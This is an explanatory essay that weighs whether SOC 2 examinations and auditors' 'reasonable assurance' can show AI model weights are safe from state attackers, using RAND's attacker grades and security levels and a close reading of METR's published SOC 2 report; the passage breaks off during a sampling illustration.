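# Can SOC 2 criteria and reasonable assurance show that AI model weights are safe from state attackers?

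## Model weights, state attackers and security audits

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls that a service provider uses to protect its systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and companies show the resulting reports to customers, business partners and regulators. AI developers can commission these reports too. How useful such a report is for judging the risk that a foreign state will steal the weights depends on what the state wants, what means it has, and what the accountant does.

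### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why weights deserve more protection than most of what an AI company owns. Training a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best models of its day) takes a great deal of computing, data and skilled work, and the weights are the product of all this. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is how the weights are arranged into a model. RAND estimated that the computing costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

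A state that stole a model's weights would avoid the cost of training and could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The lack of restrictions and monitoring matters most if the model is good at things a state might want to do secretly. RAND mentions cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas where misuse worries governments. The weights can also reveal some of the inventions that went into them, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting the know-how behind AI models, points out.

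Weights are at least easier to guard than ideas. An engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in her head, but the weights of a large model fill terabytes, and a transfer of that size is something a security team can hope to notice or block. Most people who use the weights have no need to read the whole file either. Against this, a commercial model has to be available online at all hours, so its owner cannot simply lock the weights in a vault. (None of this applies to models whose weights the developer publishes. Once the weights are public, there is no point in securing particular copies.)

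### Five grades of attacker

RAND researchers replaced the loose term "state attacker" with five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, defined by what an attacker can spend on a single operation.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
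| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far less money and skill but do have access |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
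| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state resources |

States appear in both of the last two rows, OC4 and OC5, and the budgets in those rows differ by a factor of a hundred. A developer might therefore be reasonably safe from a state's ordinary operations but unable to stop the same state if its leaders made getting the model a top priority. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 ordinary (OC4) operations a year. That is compatible with a *Washington Post* report, cited by RAND, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, although outsiders don't know how large most of them were. OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states.

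RAND admits that the scale is a simplification, since it combines money, skill, staff and prior access into one number. The simplification is visible in OC3, which groups a disgruntled researcher with a criminal gang. RAND groups them because robust defense against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

### How experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's concluding chapter) from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, including two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published records, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are common hacking methods, such as exploiting software that hasn't been updated. Others involve bribery, tampering with a supplier's products, or armed break-ins. The researchers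 could cite a real case for most vectors. They included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or because several experts vouched for cases outside the public record.

The experts then estimated how likely an operation of each grade would be to succeed with each vector. RAND's scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The researchers showed the experts draft scores, collected objections, and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rough summaries of opinion, except that the researchers rejected any claim that a documented case contradicted.

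Social engineering, or tricking employees into giving up access, scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upward. Getting a spy hired scores 1 below OC4, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Across the whole table, 2 vectors get the top score for OC3, 9 for OC4 and 20 for OC5. Nine vectors score 1 for all of the lower three grades and higher for at least one of the state grades (RAND's text gives the count as eight). These nine include planted job candidates, armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, in which a spy reads secrets from a machine's physical emissions. A company that plans only for criminals could leave out all nine without being careless by its own standards.

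These scores rate how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with common defenses. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker materially closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so the scores are not the odds of losing the weights. Because each score covers only one operation, a state that keeps trying has a better chance of success than the table shows.

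The scores are also least certain for state attackers, the group of most interest here. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state grades. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases will tend to be too low. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state working in secret, and a developer has a harder problem if its own government is willing to use force or legal power against it at home.

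### Five security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the grades of attacker. An SL3 system can likely thwart OC3 operations, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most OC4 operations. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

The researchers first used the scores to decide which security measures each level should include. They put a measure against a given attack in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that attack. For example, attackers up to OC3 score 1 for side-channel attacks and OC4 attackers score 2, so protection against the simplest of these attacks first appears in the list for SL4, with more advanced countermeasures at SL5. The researchers then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add redundancy in case some defenses fail. The lists include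 two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5.

Each level includes everything below it. At SL2, a company keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own devices, and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3, it adds a program against insider threats and lets authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store. At SL5, except for production use, the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection and lets no one near them unsupervised. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A draft standard for SL5 has since appeared.

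Each level is defined by a goal, which is to keep out a certain grade of attacker. The list of measures is a benchmark, RAND's estimate of the least that a system meeting the goal would contain. A company could therefore implement the whole list and still miss the goal, or reach the goal by a somewhat different route. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it issues no certificates. Certificates for the upper levels would also be hard to issue, because competent people could disagree about whether a company had reached SL4. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

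### What happens in a SOC 2 examination

RAND's levels start from an attacker. A SOC 2 examination starts from what management has promised.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) shows who does what in a SOC 2 examination. METR is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI systems acting autonomously, and the report covers the platform on which it evaluates AI models. METR's management described the system, identified the risks to it and designed the controls. Management also chose which of the AICPA's trust services criteria to apply, selecting only the Security category. These criteria are broad statements of what good controls should achieve. Management then signed an assertion that the description was fair and the controls suitably designed.

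The auditor, an independent firm called Insight Assurance, gathered evidence on those claims and gave its own opinion with reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. It judged the controls against METR's "service commitments and system requirements", meaning what METR has promised its users and what it needs from the system. This is normal for a SOC 2 report, which the accounting firm KPMG describes as covering the controls that management has put in place in light of its own commitments. The auditor did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts METR's platform, and assumed that Amazon had certain controls of its own.

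A Type 1 report, one of the two types of SOC 2 report, covers the design of the controls at a single date. For METR, the auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, provided that they operated effectively on that date and that Amazon applied the controls expected of it. The auditor gave no opinion on whether METR's controls did operate effectively.

A Type 2 report covers the design and operation of controls over a period of time. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026), for example, covers the controls on the company's ICMD digital platform from March 1, 2025, to February 28, 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the accountant in a Type 2 engagement also describes the tests performed and their results.

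METR, for example, reviews every quarter who can access which systems. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor considers whether such a review, if done properly, is a sound way to limit access. In a Type 2 examination covering a year, the auditor would also want evidence that staff had carried out the reviews, such as dated records and a list of the accounts they closed. This evidence is valuable because many sensible policies are never carried out. But neither type requires the auditor to steal a password and test what it gives access to.

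### Three questions to ask of any security regime

Security regimes differ in who chooses the controls, whether they name an attacker, and whether anyone tests the system by attacking it. These can vary independently, so a single ranking from lax to strict, with SOC 2 near the lax end, would obscure the differences.

Under SOC 2, management chooses the controls, whereas in a prescriptive regime an outside body chooses them. RAND warns that a company can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure because nothing in the framework is concrete enough to correct it, while a very prescriptive framework can draw a company's attention away from its own weak points and toward a fixed list of requirements. RAND finds flexibility reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. It is less comfortable with flexibility where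 the rest of society would share the damage, and the theft of model weights could be such a case.

A standard can prescribe controls without specifying how strong an attacker they should stop. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three lists of security controls, one each for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact information systems. Impact here means the harm that a security failure would do. Two systems with the same impact level start from the same list, even if a foreign intelligence service has spent years trying to get into only one of them. NIST does give guidance on tailoring the lists, and a high-impact system is presumably more attractive to capable attackers. Still, an impact level measures harm, and it does not show whether the controls would hold against a hundred professionals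 working for a year.

RAND's later work on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, illustrates the reverse case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five grades of attacker, with the same staff numbers and budgets, and describe what protection each grade would probably call for. They present their framework as "conditional rather than prescriptive", so organizations decide which insights to protect and against whom. Nobody enforces the framework, but a government could easily build an enforceable regime along these lines. It could order a developer to keep OC4 operations away from its weights and let the developer choose how.

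Even if a regime prescribes controls and names an attacker, someone still has to check whether the controls work. In a separate study of compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, among others, RAND treats security requirements and the verification of compliance as two distinct elements. To verify compliance, an inspector may read documents and interview staff, or hired specialists may try to break in. The second approach is called penetration testing, or red-teaming when the specialists imitate a particular adversary.

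Any arrangement for choosing controls can include attack tests. METR's SOC 2 report covers regular penetration tests of its platform because METR promises to run them. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and its benchmark for SL4 adds deliberate attempts to smuggle the weights out. The strength of the testers matters as much as whether a test took place. If two consultants fail to break into a system in two weeks, that is decent evidence that it can resist OC2 attackers but very little evidence that it can resist OC4 attackers.

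## A published SOC 2 report, read against a state attacker

Companies seldom publish their full SOC 2 reports, partly because auditors restrict who may use them. The auditor's letter in METR's report limits its use to METR's management, users and business partners, the accountants who serve them, and regulators who understand the system and the limits of internal control. METR has nevertheless put the whole report on its website, including every control listed against the criteria. The auditor signed it on December 16, 2025, four and a half months after the date its opinion covers.

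METR has about 30 staff and develops no frontier model. The most sensitive data it describes are facts about partners' unreleased models, such as their performance, identity or existence. METR does not claim that the platform could withstand a state, and it may not need to. Its report is useful here as an example for considering what a reader could conclude about state attackers if a frontier developer published the same kind of report, with similar controls.

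### From promises to controls

METR's management wrote the commitments, identified the risks, chose the controls and asserted that they were good enough. The auditor came in only at the last step, to judge whether the controls suited those commitments, so its conclusion depends on what management had promised. (The opinion uses "reasonable assurance" both for how sure the auditor is and for how well the controls should work.)

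METR lists six principal security commitments:

- system settings designed to let authorized users in and to keep unauthorized users away from information that they don't need for their role
- intrusion detection systems, to prevent and identify attacks from outside
- regular vulnerability scans of the system and network, and penetration tests of the production environment
- procedures for managing security incidents and breaches, including notification
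- encryption of customer data in storage and in transit
- data retention and disposal

All six commitments describe things that METR has or does, and none specifies how hard it should be for an intruder to get in. For example, METR promises to use intrusion detection systems, and it can keep that commitment even if the systems would miss a patient professional. The commitment about access comes closest to promising a result, but METR promises only settings "designed to" restrict unauthorized users. A spy could therefore copy data from such a platform even if its owner kept all six commitments.

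METR's promises also don't fully match its controls. It promises penetration tests, but none of the listed controls is a penetration test. The nearest are continuous vulnerability scans, which automatically look for known weaknesses, and annual self-assessments. METR may well run the tests, since it also mentions consulting security firms to find vulnerabilities. But the report doesn't include who the testers are, how long they get or what they may try, all of which a reader worried about state attackers would want to know.

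### Seven controls against outsiders

CC6.6 is the criterion most directly relevant to foreign hackers. It comes from the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the 2017 text with minor later changes. CC6.6 requires a company to use logical access measures (controls over who can get into its software and data) to "protect against threats from sources outside its system boundaries". Such sources range from a teenager with a laptop to a foreign intelligence service. METR lists seven controls under this criterion.

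| METR's control | What it makes harder | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorized employees can reach production systems remotely, through an approved encrypted connection | Connecting from the open internet | An intruder with an employee's login or laptop |
| An intrusion detection system monitors the network continuously | Noisy or familiar attacks | How well it detects quiet or new ones |
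| Secure protocols encrypt confidential data sent over public networks | Reading intercepted traffic | Theft from the machines at either end |
| Staff review firewall rules at least annually | Using forgotten openings | Openings that appear between reviews |
| Firewalls block unauthorized access | Connecting directly to internal machines | Attacks through permitted connections |
| Written hardening standards follow industry best practices, with an annual review | Exploiting careless settings | Which practices, and which attackers they stop |
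| Staff patch systems routinely and when they learn of vulnerabilities | Exploiting known software flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported |

METR doesn't say which grade of attacker each of these controls is meant for, so readers can only roughly estimate which attackers each one would hinder. Elsewhere in the report, METR says it installs critical security patches within three days of identifying them and others within seven. This would hinder attackers who depend on published flaws, as OC1 and OC2 attackers usually must. But the three days start only when somebody identifies the problem. RAND's OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and they could exploit an unreported flaw for a long time before METR had anything to patch.

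Encryption in transit is a stronger control. RAND expects OC4 attackers to intercept communications, but sound modern encryption can make the intercepted traffic useless even to them. The seven controls therefore differ in strength, and even the strongest is of limited help because an attacker can choose another way in. RAND's experts gave tricking employees the top score for attackers from OC3 upward. An attacker who tricks a METR employee out of a login may arrive through the approved encrypted connection, looking like an authorized user. Under a different criterion, METR lists a control on how users prove who they are. It calls for "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys", where MFA means a second proof of identity and SSH keys are cryptographic credentials. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether every login needs a second proof.

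An OC4 operation, which lasts about a year in RAND's scheme, could also fit between two annual reviews of the firewall rules. RAND's scores are already based on a technology company with common defenses. "Industry best practices" are presumably better than those, but readers can't tell how much better without METR's hardening standards, which are not in the report.

Together, the controls would still probably stop most amateurs and cause professional opportunists some trouble. That estimate is based only on the controls' wording, and the auditor made no such finding.

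### Where a state could enter the risk assessment

If a company named foreign intelligence services as a threat, it would most naturally do so under CC3.2, the criterion on identifying and analyzing risks. The AICPA suggests that companies identify their information assets, decide how critical each one is, identify threats to them (including malicious acts), and estimate the likelihood and impact of those threats. A developer that did this conscientiously for its weights would find it hard to overlook state attackers.

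METR lists four controls under CC3.2. It assesses risks at least annually, considering threats, fraud, and environmental, regulatory and technological changes. It has a written program for identifying threats, rating their significance and choosing responses. It keeps an inventory of critical suppliers and reviews them every year. It has a plan for continuing or recovering its work after a disaster, and it tests the plan annually. These controls require METR to consider threats but don't specify any particular one. METR records the results in an unpublished risk register, which may well list states among the threats.

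Even if they do, a lot depends on the scoring. METR rates each risk by likelihood and impact, and management creates tasks for risks that score highly on both. This is a sensible way for a small organization to set priorities, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose that an AI developer used the same rule and faced a 50 percent chance of an ordinary breach costing $20 million and a 2 percent chance of a state theft doing $10 billion of damage. The expected losses are $10 million and $200 million. The ordinary breach might score highly on both likelihood and impact, and so lead to a task. The state theft would not lead to one, because its likelihood score would be very low, even though its expected loss is 20 times as large.

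(These numbers are invented, and a real developer could not know the 2 percent anyway.)

A high score need not lead to a stronger defense, either. The AICPA lists accepting, avoiding, reducing and sharing a risk as possible responses. *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), by the accounting firm EY, explains that the 2022 revision also drew attention to residual risk, which is the risk that remains once controls are in place, and to management's decisions about it. METR shares some of its risk by carrying cybersecurity insurance. Insurance is a good response to many losses, but if an insurer paid a developer for stolen weights, the thief would still have them.

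### The other controls

METR lists 144 entries under the 33 criteria in the Security category, but many controls appear under several criteria, so only about 65 are distinct. None of them names an attacker or describes one by skill, money or motive. The closest they come is mentioning "security threats", fraud, and computers "commonly susceptible to malicious attacks", on which METR installs anti-malware software.

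Some of these controls would still matter against a state. METR divides its network into segments, which limits how far an intruder can get. It has procedures for withdrawing access from people who leave, within three days according to its system description. It also performs background checks on new employees. RAND's experts thought that getting a spy hired was a realistic method only for the two state grades, so a background check is one of the few controls in the list that applies to a method typical of states. But METR does not specify what the check covers, and a state can send a candidate with a clean record more easily than a criminal gang can.

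Physical security is almost absent from the list because METR rents its servers from Amazon. METR assigns the criterion on physical access to Amazon and reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report once a year. A reader who wants to know whether a spy could tamper with the servers would have to read Amazon's report, for which Amazon's management likewise made the commitments and chose the controls. The arrangement is reasonable for METR, since Amazon surely guards a data center better than a staff of 30 could, but it doesn't show how strong an intruder Amazon's guards could stop.

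### Points of focus

The AICPA lists more specific advice, called points of focus, under each criterion. CC6.6 has four in the 2020 edition: a company should restrict what people can do through each communication channel, protect login credentials that travel outside the system, require extra authentication from people connecting from outside, and install boundary protection such as firewalls and intrusion detection. METR's controls follow this advice fairly closely.

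The AICPA states that using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Management can adapt a point to its circumstances or consider other characteristics instead. The AICPA kept this rule in its 2022 revision, which produced the version that METR's auditor used. EY reports that the AICPA left the criteria themselves unchanged and expected even the longer list of points to be incomplete for most companies. The accounting firm Baker Tilly says in its summary, *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, that the company and its auditor should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

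If the AICPA added a point of focus about foreign intelligence services, companies would have to consider whether it applied to them, but they wouldn't have to defend against those services. Most would rightly decide that it didn't apply, and a frontier developer might decide the same with less justification.

### Whose outcome?

In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the AICPA (2022) called the trust services criteria "outcome-based" and said they do not require a specific set of controls. An organization sets cybersecurity objectives based on what its operations, reporting and legal duties require. It then identifies threats and vulnerabilities, assesses the risks, and designs controls to reduce those risks to "acceptable levels".

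In other fields, regulators often set the outcome and let companies choose the method. A regulator may limit the lead in drinking water, for example, and let each water company decide how to stay below the limit. Under SOC 2, management chooses the method and most of the outcome. Many of the criteria end with "to meet the entity's objectives", and the AICPA says that in a SOC 2 examination these objectives relate to the company's commitments to customers and its system requirements. System requirements can reflect laws and industry guidelines, so outsiders have some influence. But where no law or guideline deals with state attackers, management decides whether they matter and how much risk is acceptable.

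The opinion in METR's report concerns whether the controls would achieve METR's commitments, based on all the applicable criteria together. CC6.6 lacks the phrase about objectives, but it can't impose an absolute duty to keep out every outside threat, since no company could meet such a duty.

In METR's report, the auditor's description of its work includes obtaining an understanding of the commitments, but not deciding whether they are demanding enough. For a related examination called SOC for Cybersecurity, an AICPA footnote compares the accountant's responsibility to checking whether stated objectives are "reasonable in the circumstances". A SOC 2 auditor would probably also object to empty commitments, but METR's are not empty, and they are reasonable for METR. A developer could copy them and have commitments that most of the software industry would consider reasonable, even though they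 don't specify how strong an intruder the developer must be able to stop.

The AICPA's own standards also require the criteria for an examination to be complete, meaning that they should not leave out factors likely to affect the intended users' decisions. The attacker's strength is such a factor for someone deciding whether a developer's weights are safe from a state. The AICPA considers the trust services criteria suitable, and its standards treat criteria as suitable by definition if a designated committee wrote them, as one did here. This is easier to defend for customers choosing a payroll service or a cloud database than for a government official worried about espionage. The criteria serve those customers well because they mostly want to know whether the supplier is careful.

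### Two developers that both meet CC6.6

Consider two hypothetical AI developers, each with weights that a foreign state wants. The first adopts METR's seven controls word for word. The second keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It runs those copies behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave, has staff look for unreported flaws in its own software, and has a team searching for intruders day and night.

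Both companies use logical access measures to protect against outside threats. An auditor could honestly conclude that each meets CC6.6, and the two opinions could be identical apart from names and dates. On RAND's scale, the first company might be around SL2, while the second has some of the protections RAND lists for SL4. A customer would notice the difference after studying both lists of controls, but not after only seeing on each company's website that it had a SOC 2 report.

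A careful auditor might ask the first company whether seven ordinary controls are enough to protect something so valuable. The company could reply that it promised its customers ordinary protection and that the controls provide it. CC6.6 doesn't specify how strong controls must be, so the auditor could not use it to reject this answer. The company's own risk assessment might provide grounds to do so if it identified states as a serious threat. Type 2 reports would add evidence of whether each company's staff had followed the controls during the year, and the first company could pass with a dated firewall review and orderly patch records.

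The second company also gets little reward for its extra effort. The auditor's opinion on it is no more favorable than the opinion on its rival, and each ambitious control it lists is another that could fail the auditor's tests in a Type 2 examination. It therefore has a reason to leave its best measures off the list. If it does, even a customer who reads both reports in full will underestimate the difference between the companies.

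### The case for letting management choose

There are good arguments for flexible criteria, the most familiar being that systems differ. METR's report states that every system and its environment are unique, so the right combination of controls will be unique too. A fixed rule requiring guards at the company's server room would be pointless for METR, which has no server room. Under the AICPA's criteria, METR could assign physical security to Amazon. Flexibility also helps small organizations, which Baker Tilly notes may achieve proper oversight with a simpler structure than a large company would need.

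Requirements can also divert resources from better uses. In its letter, the AICPA resisted the idea that every board should have a cybersecurity specialist, because a company forced to recruit one might have to pass over someone whose skills it needed more. The same argument applies to money spent on controls that a company doesn't need.

Flexible criteria can cover new technology too. The AICPA wrote CC6.7, on restricting the transmission, movement and removal of information, years before RAND proposed hardware that limits how fast weights can leave a system, but the criterion covers such hardware as written. When new threats emerge, the AICPA can revise the points of focus without changing the criteria. EY gives the example of ransomware, in which criminals make a company's data unusable and demand payment. As these attacks became more common, the AICPA added a point of focus about threats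 to data recovery.

Flexible criteria also don't lock companies into old methods. METR, for example, requires passwords to follow its own policy, which it can change the next day if experts change their minds about what makes a good password. A company under a detailed legal rule might have to wait years for an amendment. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US auditors of public companies, combined several of these attractions when it promoted a "flexible, yet comprehensive, market-based solution" in *help shape aicpa cybersecurity risk management Initiative* (2019).

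METR's report supports some of this. An auditor was able to apply criteria from 2017 to a platform for testing AI models. METR also reported that it was moving to different evaluation software, which an auditor could examine under the same criteria.

The evidence for tailoring is weaker. None of METR's 65 or so controls mentions AI models, evaluations or the sandboxes (closed-off environments) in which the evaluations run, and a payroll company could adopt most of the list unchanged. METR's description of its system includes some measures that suit its unusual data, such as using code names, keeping information within small groups, and encrypting data before it reaches the server. But these measures are not in the list of controls under the criteria. Generic controls may suit METR well. The criteria are flexible enough for a company to fit its controls to its own risks, but whether it does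 so depends on the company and, to some extent, on its auditor.

The accounting profession has noticed this risk. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that accounting firms are performing more SOC 2 examinations, and that the AICPA wants peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to look for the resulting problems. According to CertPro, a compliance company, the guidance advises reviewers to examine how firms use templates and automation, and whether they adapt their procedures to each client.

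The AICPA has also been slow to address AI explicitly in the criteria. It proposed a revision in October 2026, with comments due by January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Fitzgerald (2026), writing for the compliance software company Secureframe, calls it the first substantive rewrite since 2017. The revision would add AI risk to many of the points of focus and introduce criteria for resilience testing and data disposal, but only for examinations that begin on or after December 31, 2027. Companies can address AI risks sooner. Meanwhile, the AICPA has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a separate certification covering the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Presumably both organizations believe that customers have questions about AI that a SOC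 2 report leaves open.

RAND worries about flexibility when outsiders share the damage. That concern hardly applies to METR's ordinary risks, because partners whose secrets leaked would stop sharing them with METR. It does apply to a developer guarding weights against a state, and much of what the developer would need to know about the threat is classified. The developer could commit to defending against a state attacker, and would then need controls to match, but the criteria do not require that commitment.

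Most arguments for flexibility support letting a company choose its own methods, such as firewalls, password rules and hardware. They would hold even if somebody else decided which attackers the company had to stop. One argument for letting management decide that too is that preparing for a state attacker is very expensive, and most companies, such as a payroll company, have nothing that a state would spend millions to steal. This argument is much less persuasive for a company that holds the weights of a frontier model.

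## What reasonable assurance means when an attacker chooses the target

Suppose a frontier developer promised to protect its model weights from state attackers, and an auditor gave a favorable opinion on its controls. Readers would still want to know how likely the opinion was to be right and how likely the controls were to work. Accountants use the phrase "reasonable assurance" for both. They also use it for financial statements, where the usual problem is a wrong figure rather than an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

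### Examinations, reviews and agreed procedures

The Center for Audit Quality, or CAQ (2022), described reasonable assurance as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" in a letter about attestation standards. Attestation means reporting on something another party is responsible for, such as a company's controls. In *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements*, CAMICO, an insurer of accountants, writes that the accountant gathers enough appropriate evidence to reach reasonable conclusions about whether the subject meets the criteria "in all material respects", which means apart from flaws too small to matter to the report's users. Neither definition includes a percentage.

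A SOC 2 engagement is an examination, which gives reasonable assurance. A review gives only limited assurance. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), by AICPA staff, explains that a review requires less evidence than an examination. A reviewer mostly asks questions and analyzes figures, although questions alone are not enough. Under the proposed revisions, a reviewer would not have to obtain evidence that the company's information was accurate and complete. If a developer supplied a list of everyone who could read its weights, an examiner would have to check that nobody was missing from the list, but a reviewer would not.

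According to an international auditing *Glossary* (2009), accountants giving reasonable assurance word their conclusion positively, while those giving limited assurance accept a higher risk of error and word theirs negatively. An examiner giving reasonable assurance might write that the controls were suitably designed, while a reviewer giving limited assurance might write that nothing had suggested otherwise.

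Accountants also offer agreed-upon procedures, in which they perform checks the parties have chosen and report the findings without giving an opinion. CAQ points out that parties sometimes settle for this service even when their contract calls for an "audit". A customer who hears that a developer's security was audited should therefore ask which service the accountant performed.

The AICPA's proposed revisions would not take effect until June 15, 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* (2026). The proposal drew 23 responses by the June 30, 2026, deadline, according to the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026).

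### The same phrase twice

METR's auditor wrote that it had to obtain reasonable assurance about whether METR's controls were "suitably designed to provide reasonable assurance" that METR would meet its commitments. The first "reasonable assurance" describes the auditor's confidence in its opinion, and the second describes how strong the controls are. A locksmith can be almost certain that a cheap lock would delay a burglar for two minutes, and more tests would make the locksmith surer of that estimate without making the lock stronger. Similarly, doubling the number of tests could make an auditor more confident in the opinion, but the controls would improve only if the developer fixed problems that the tests revealed.

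A theft would not prove the auditor's opinion wrong, because the controls need to provide only reasonable assurance that the company meets its commitments. The controls could have met that standard and still failed to stop a lucky or very skilled thief.

Reasonable assurance also allows for catching a problem after it happens. Under the AICPA's auditing standard *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), good controls provide reasonable assurance that a company will prevent unauthorized use of its assets, or detect and correct it in time. This works for money because a company may be able to recover a false payment days after making it. A developer that discovers a state has copied its weights can fix the vulnerability, but it can't get the copy back.

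### Attestation risk

Attestation risk is the risk that an accountant gives a wrong opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *AT Section 9101* requires an examiner to make this risk "appropriately low for the high degree of assurance" that an examination gives. This is nearly circular because it explains low risk by high assurance. It also leaves the actual level of risk to the accountant's judgment.

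An accountant can reduce attestation risk by reporting on a modest claim. The same PCAOB text discusses examinations of defense contractors' ethics programs, in which the accountant checks whether the program operated during the period and supports the contractor's answers to a questionnaire. The accountant gives no assurance that individual employees obeyed the code of ethics, which would be much harder to establish.

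For financial statements, Journal of Accountancy breaks the equivalent risk into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an important error would occur if the company had no controls against it. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it as well.

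An auditor can adapt these factors to a security claim. Suppose management claims that it removes everyone's access within three days of their departure. The claim might easily be false because the company has a hundred systems and staff forget some of them (inherent risk, say 40 percent). The company's quarterly review might not catch the error (control risk, 25 percent), and the auditor's sample might miss the forgotten accounts (detection risk, 20 percent). The risk of a wrong opinion is then 2 percent. The auditor controls only detection risk. If the quarterly review were twice as likely to fail, the auditor would have to halve detection risk, usually by testing more, to keep the risk of a wrong opinion at 2 percent.

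Auditors' judgment is less tidy than this multiplication. In a SOC 2 examination, the factors are harder to separate because the controls are themselves being examined. AICPA staff write in the Journal of Accountancy that when an accountant examines whether controls work, the right level at which to assess risk depends on the underlying objective. For SOC 2, that objective comes from management's commitments, so a weakness that only a state could exploit need not make the opinion wrong.

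The 2 percent is the risk that the auditor accepts a false claim about departing employees. Neither that figure nor any of these factors is the probability that someone steals the weights. Even if the claim is true and the auditor correctly accepts it, a spy who still works at the company keeps her access.

### Human error and circumvention

SOC 2 reports warn that controls have limits. In METR's report, the auditor mentions "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". The auditor adds that, after the examination, changing conditions may make the controls inadequate, and staff may follow them less carefully.

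For most purposes, this warning is a sensible reminder that controls can fail. The AICPA's standard on financial reporting controls lists the usual causes: people make poor judgments, procedures break down, employees collude, and managers override the rules. Collusion and override are deliberate, so accountants already consider dishonesty, and the AICPA's proposed revisions would require more thorough work on suspected fraud. But the dishonest people they consider are mostly inside the company. An outsider with a year and a large staff can work full time on getting around the controls, including by looking for human errors to exploit.

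An accountant also approaches the work differently from an attacker. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older attestation standard, calls for the accountant to be impartial rather than "an advocate or an adversary." This is the right attitude for judging a client's claims. The same standard allows the accountant to hire specialists, who could try to break in, but a SOC 2 examination doesn't require such an attempt.

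The next three examples use invented numbers to illustrate the difference between ordinary error and a determined attacker. No auditor has endorsed these numbers as a definition of reasonable assurance.

### Illustration: no deviations in 25 samples

In a Type 2 examination, an auditor may test a control by sampling the occasions when staff should have carried it out. A deviation is an occasion when they didn't. Suppose the auditor samples 25 occasions at random and finds no deviations.

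If the true deviation rate is p, the chance that n random items contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

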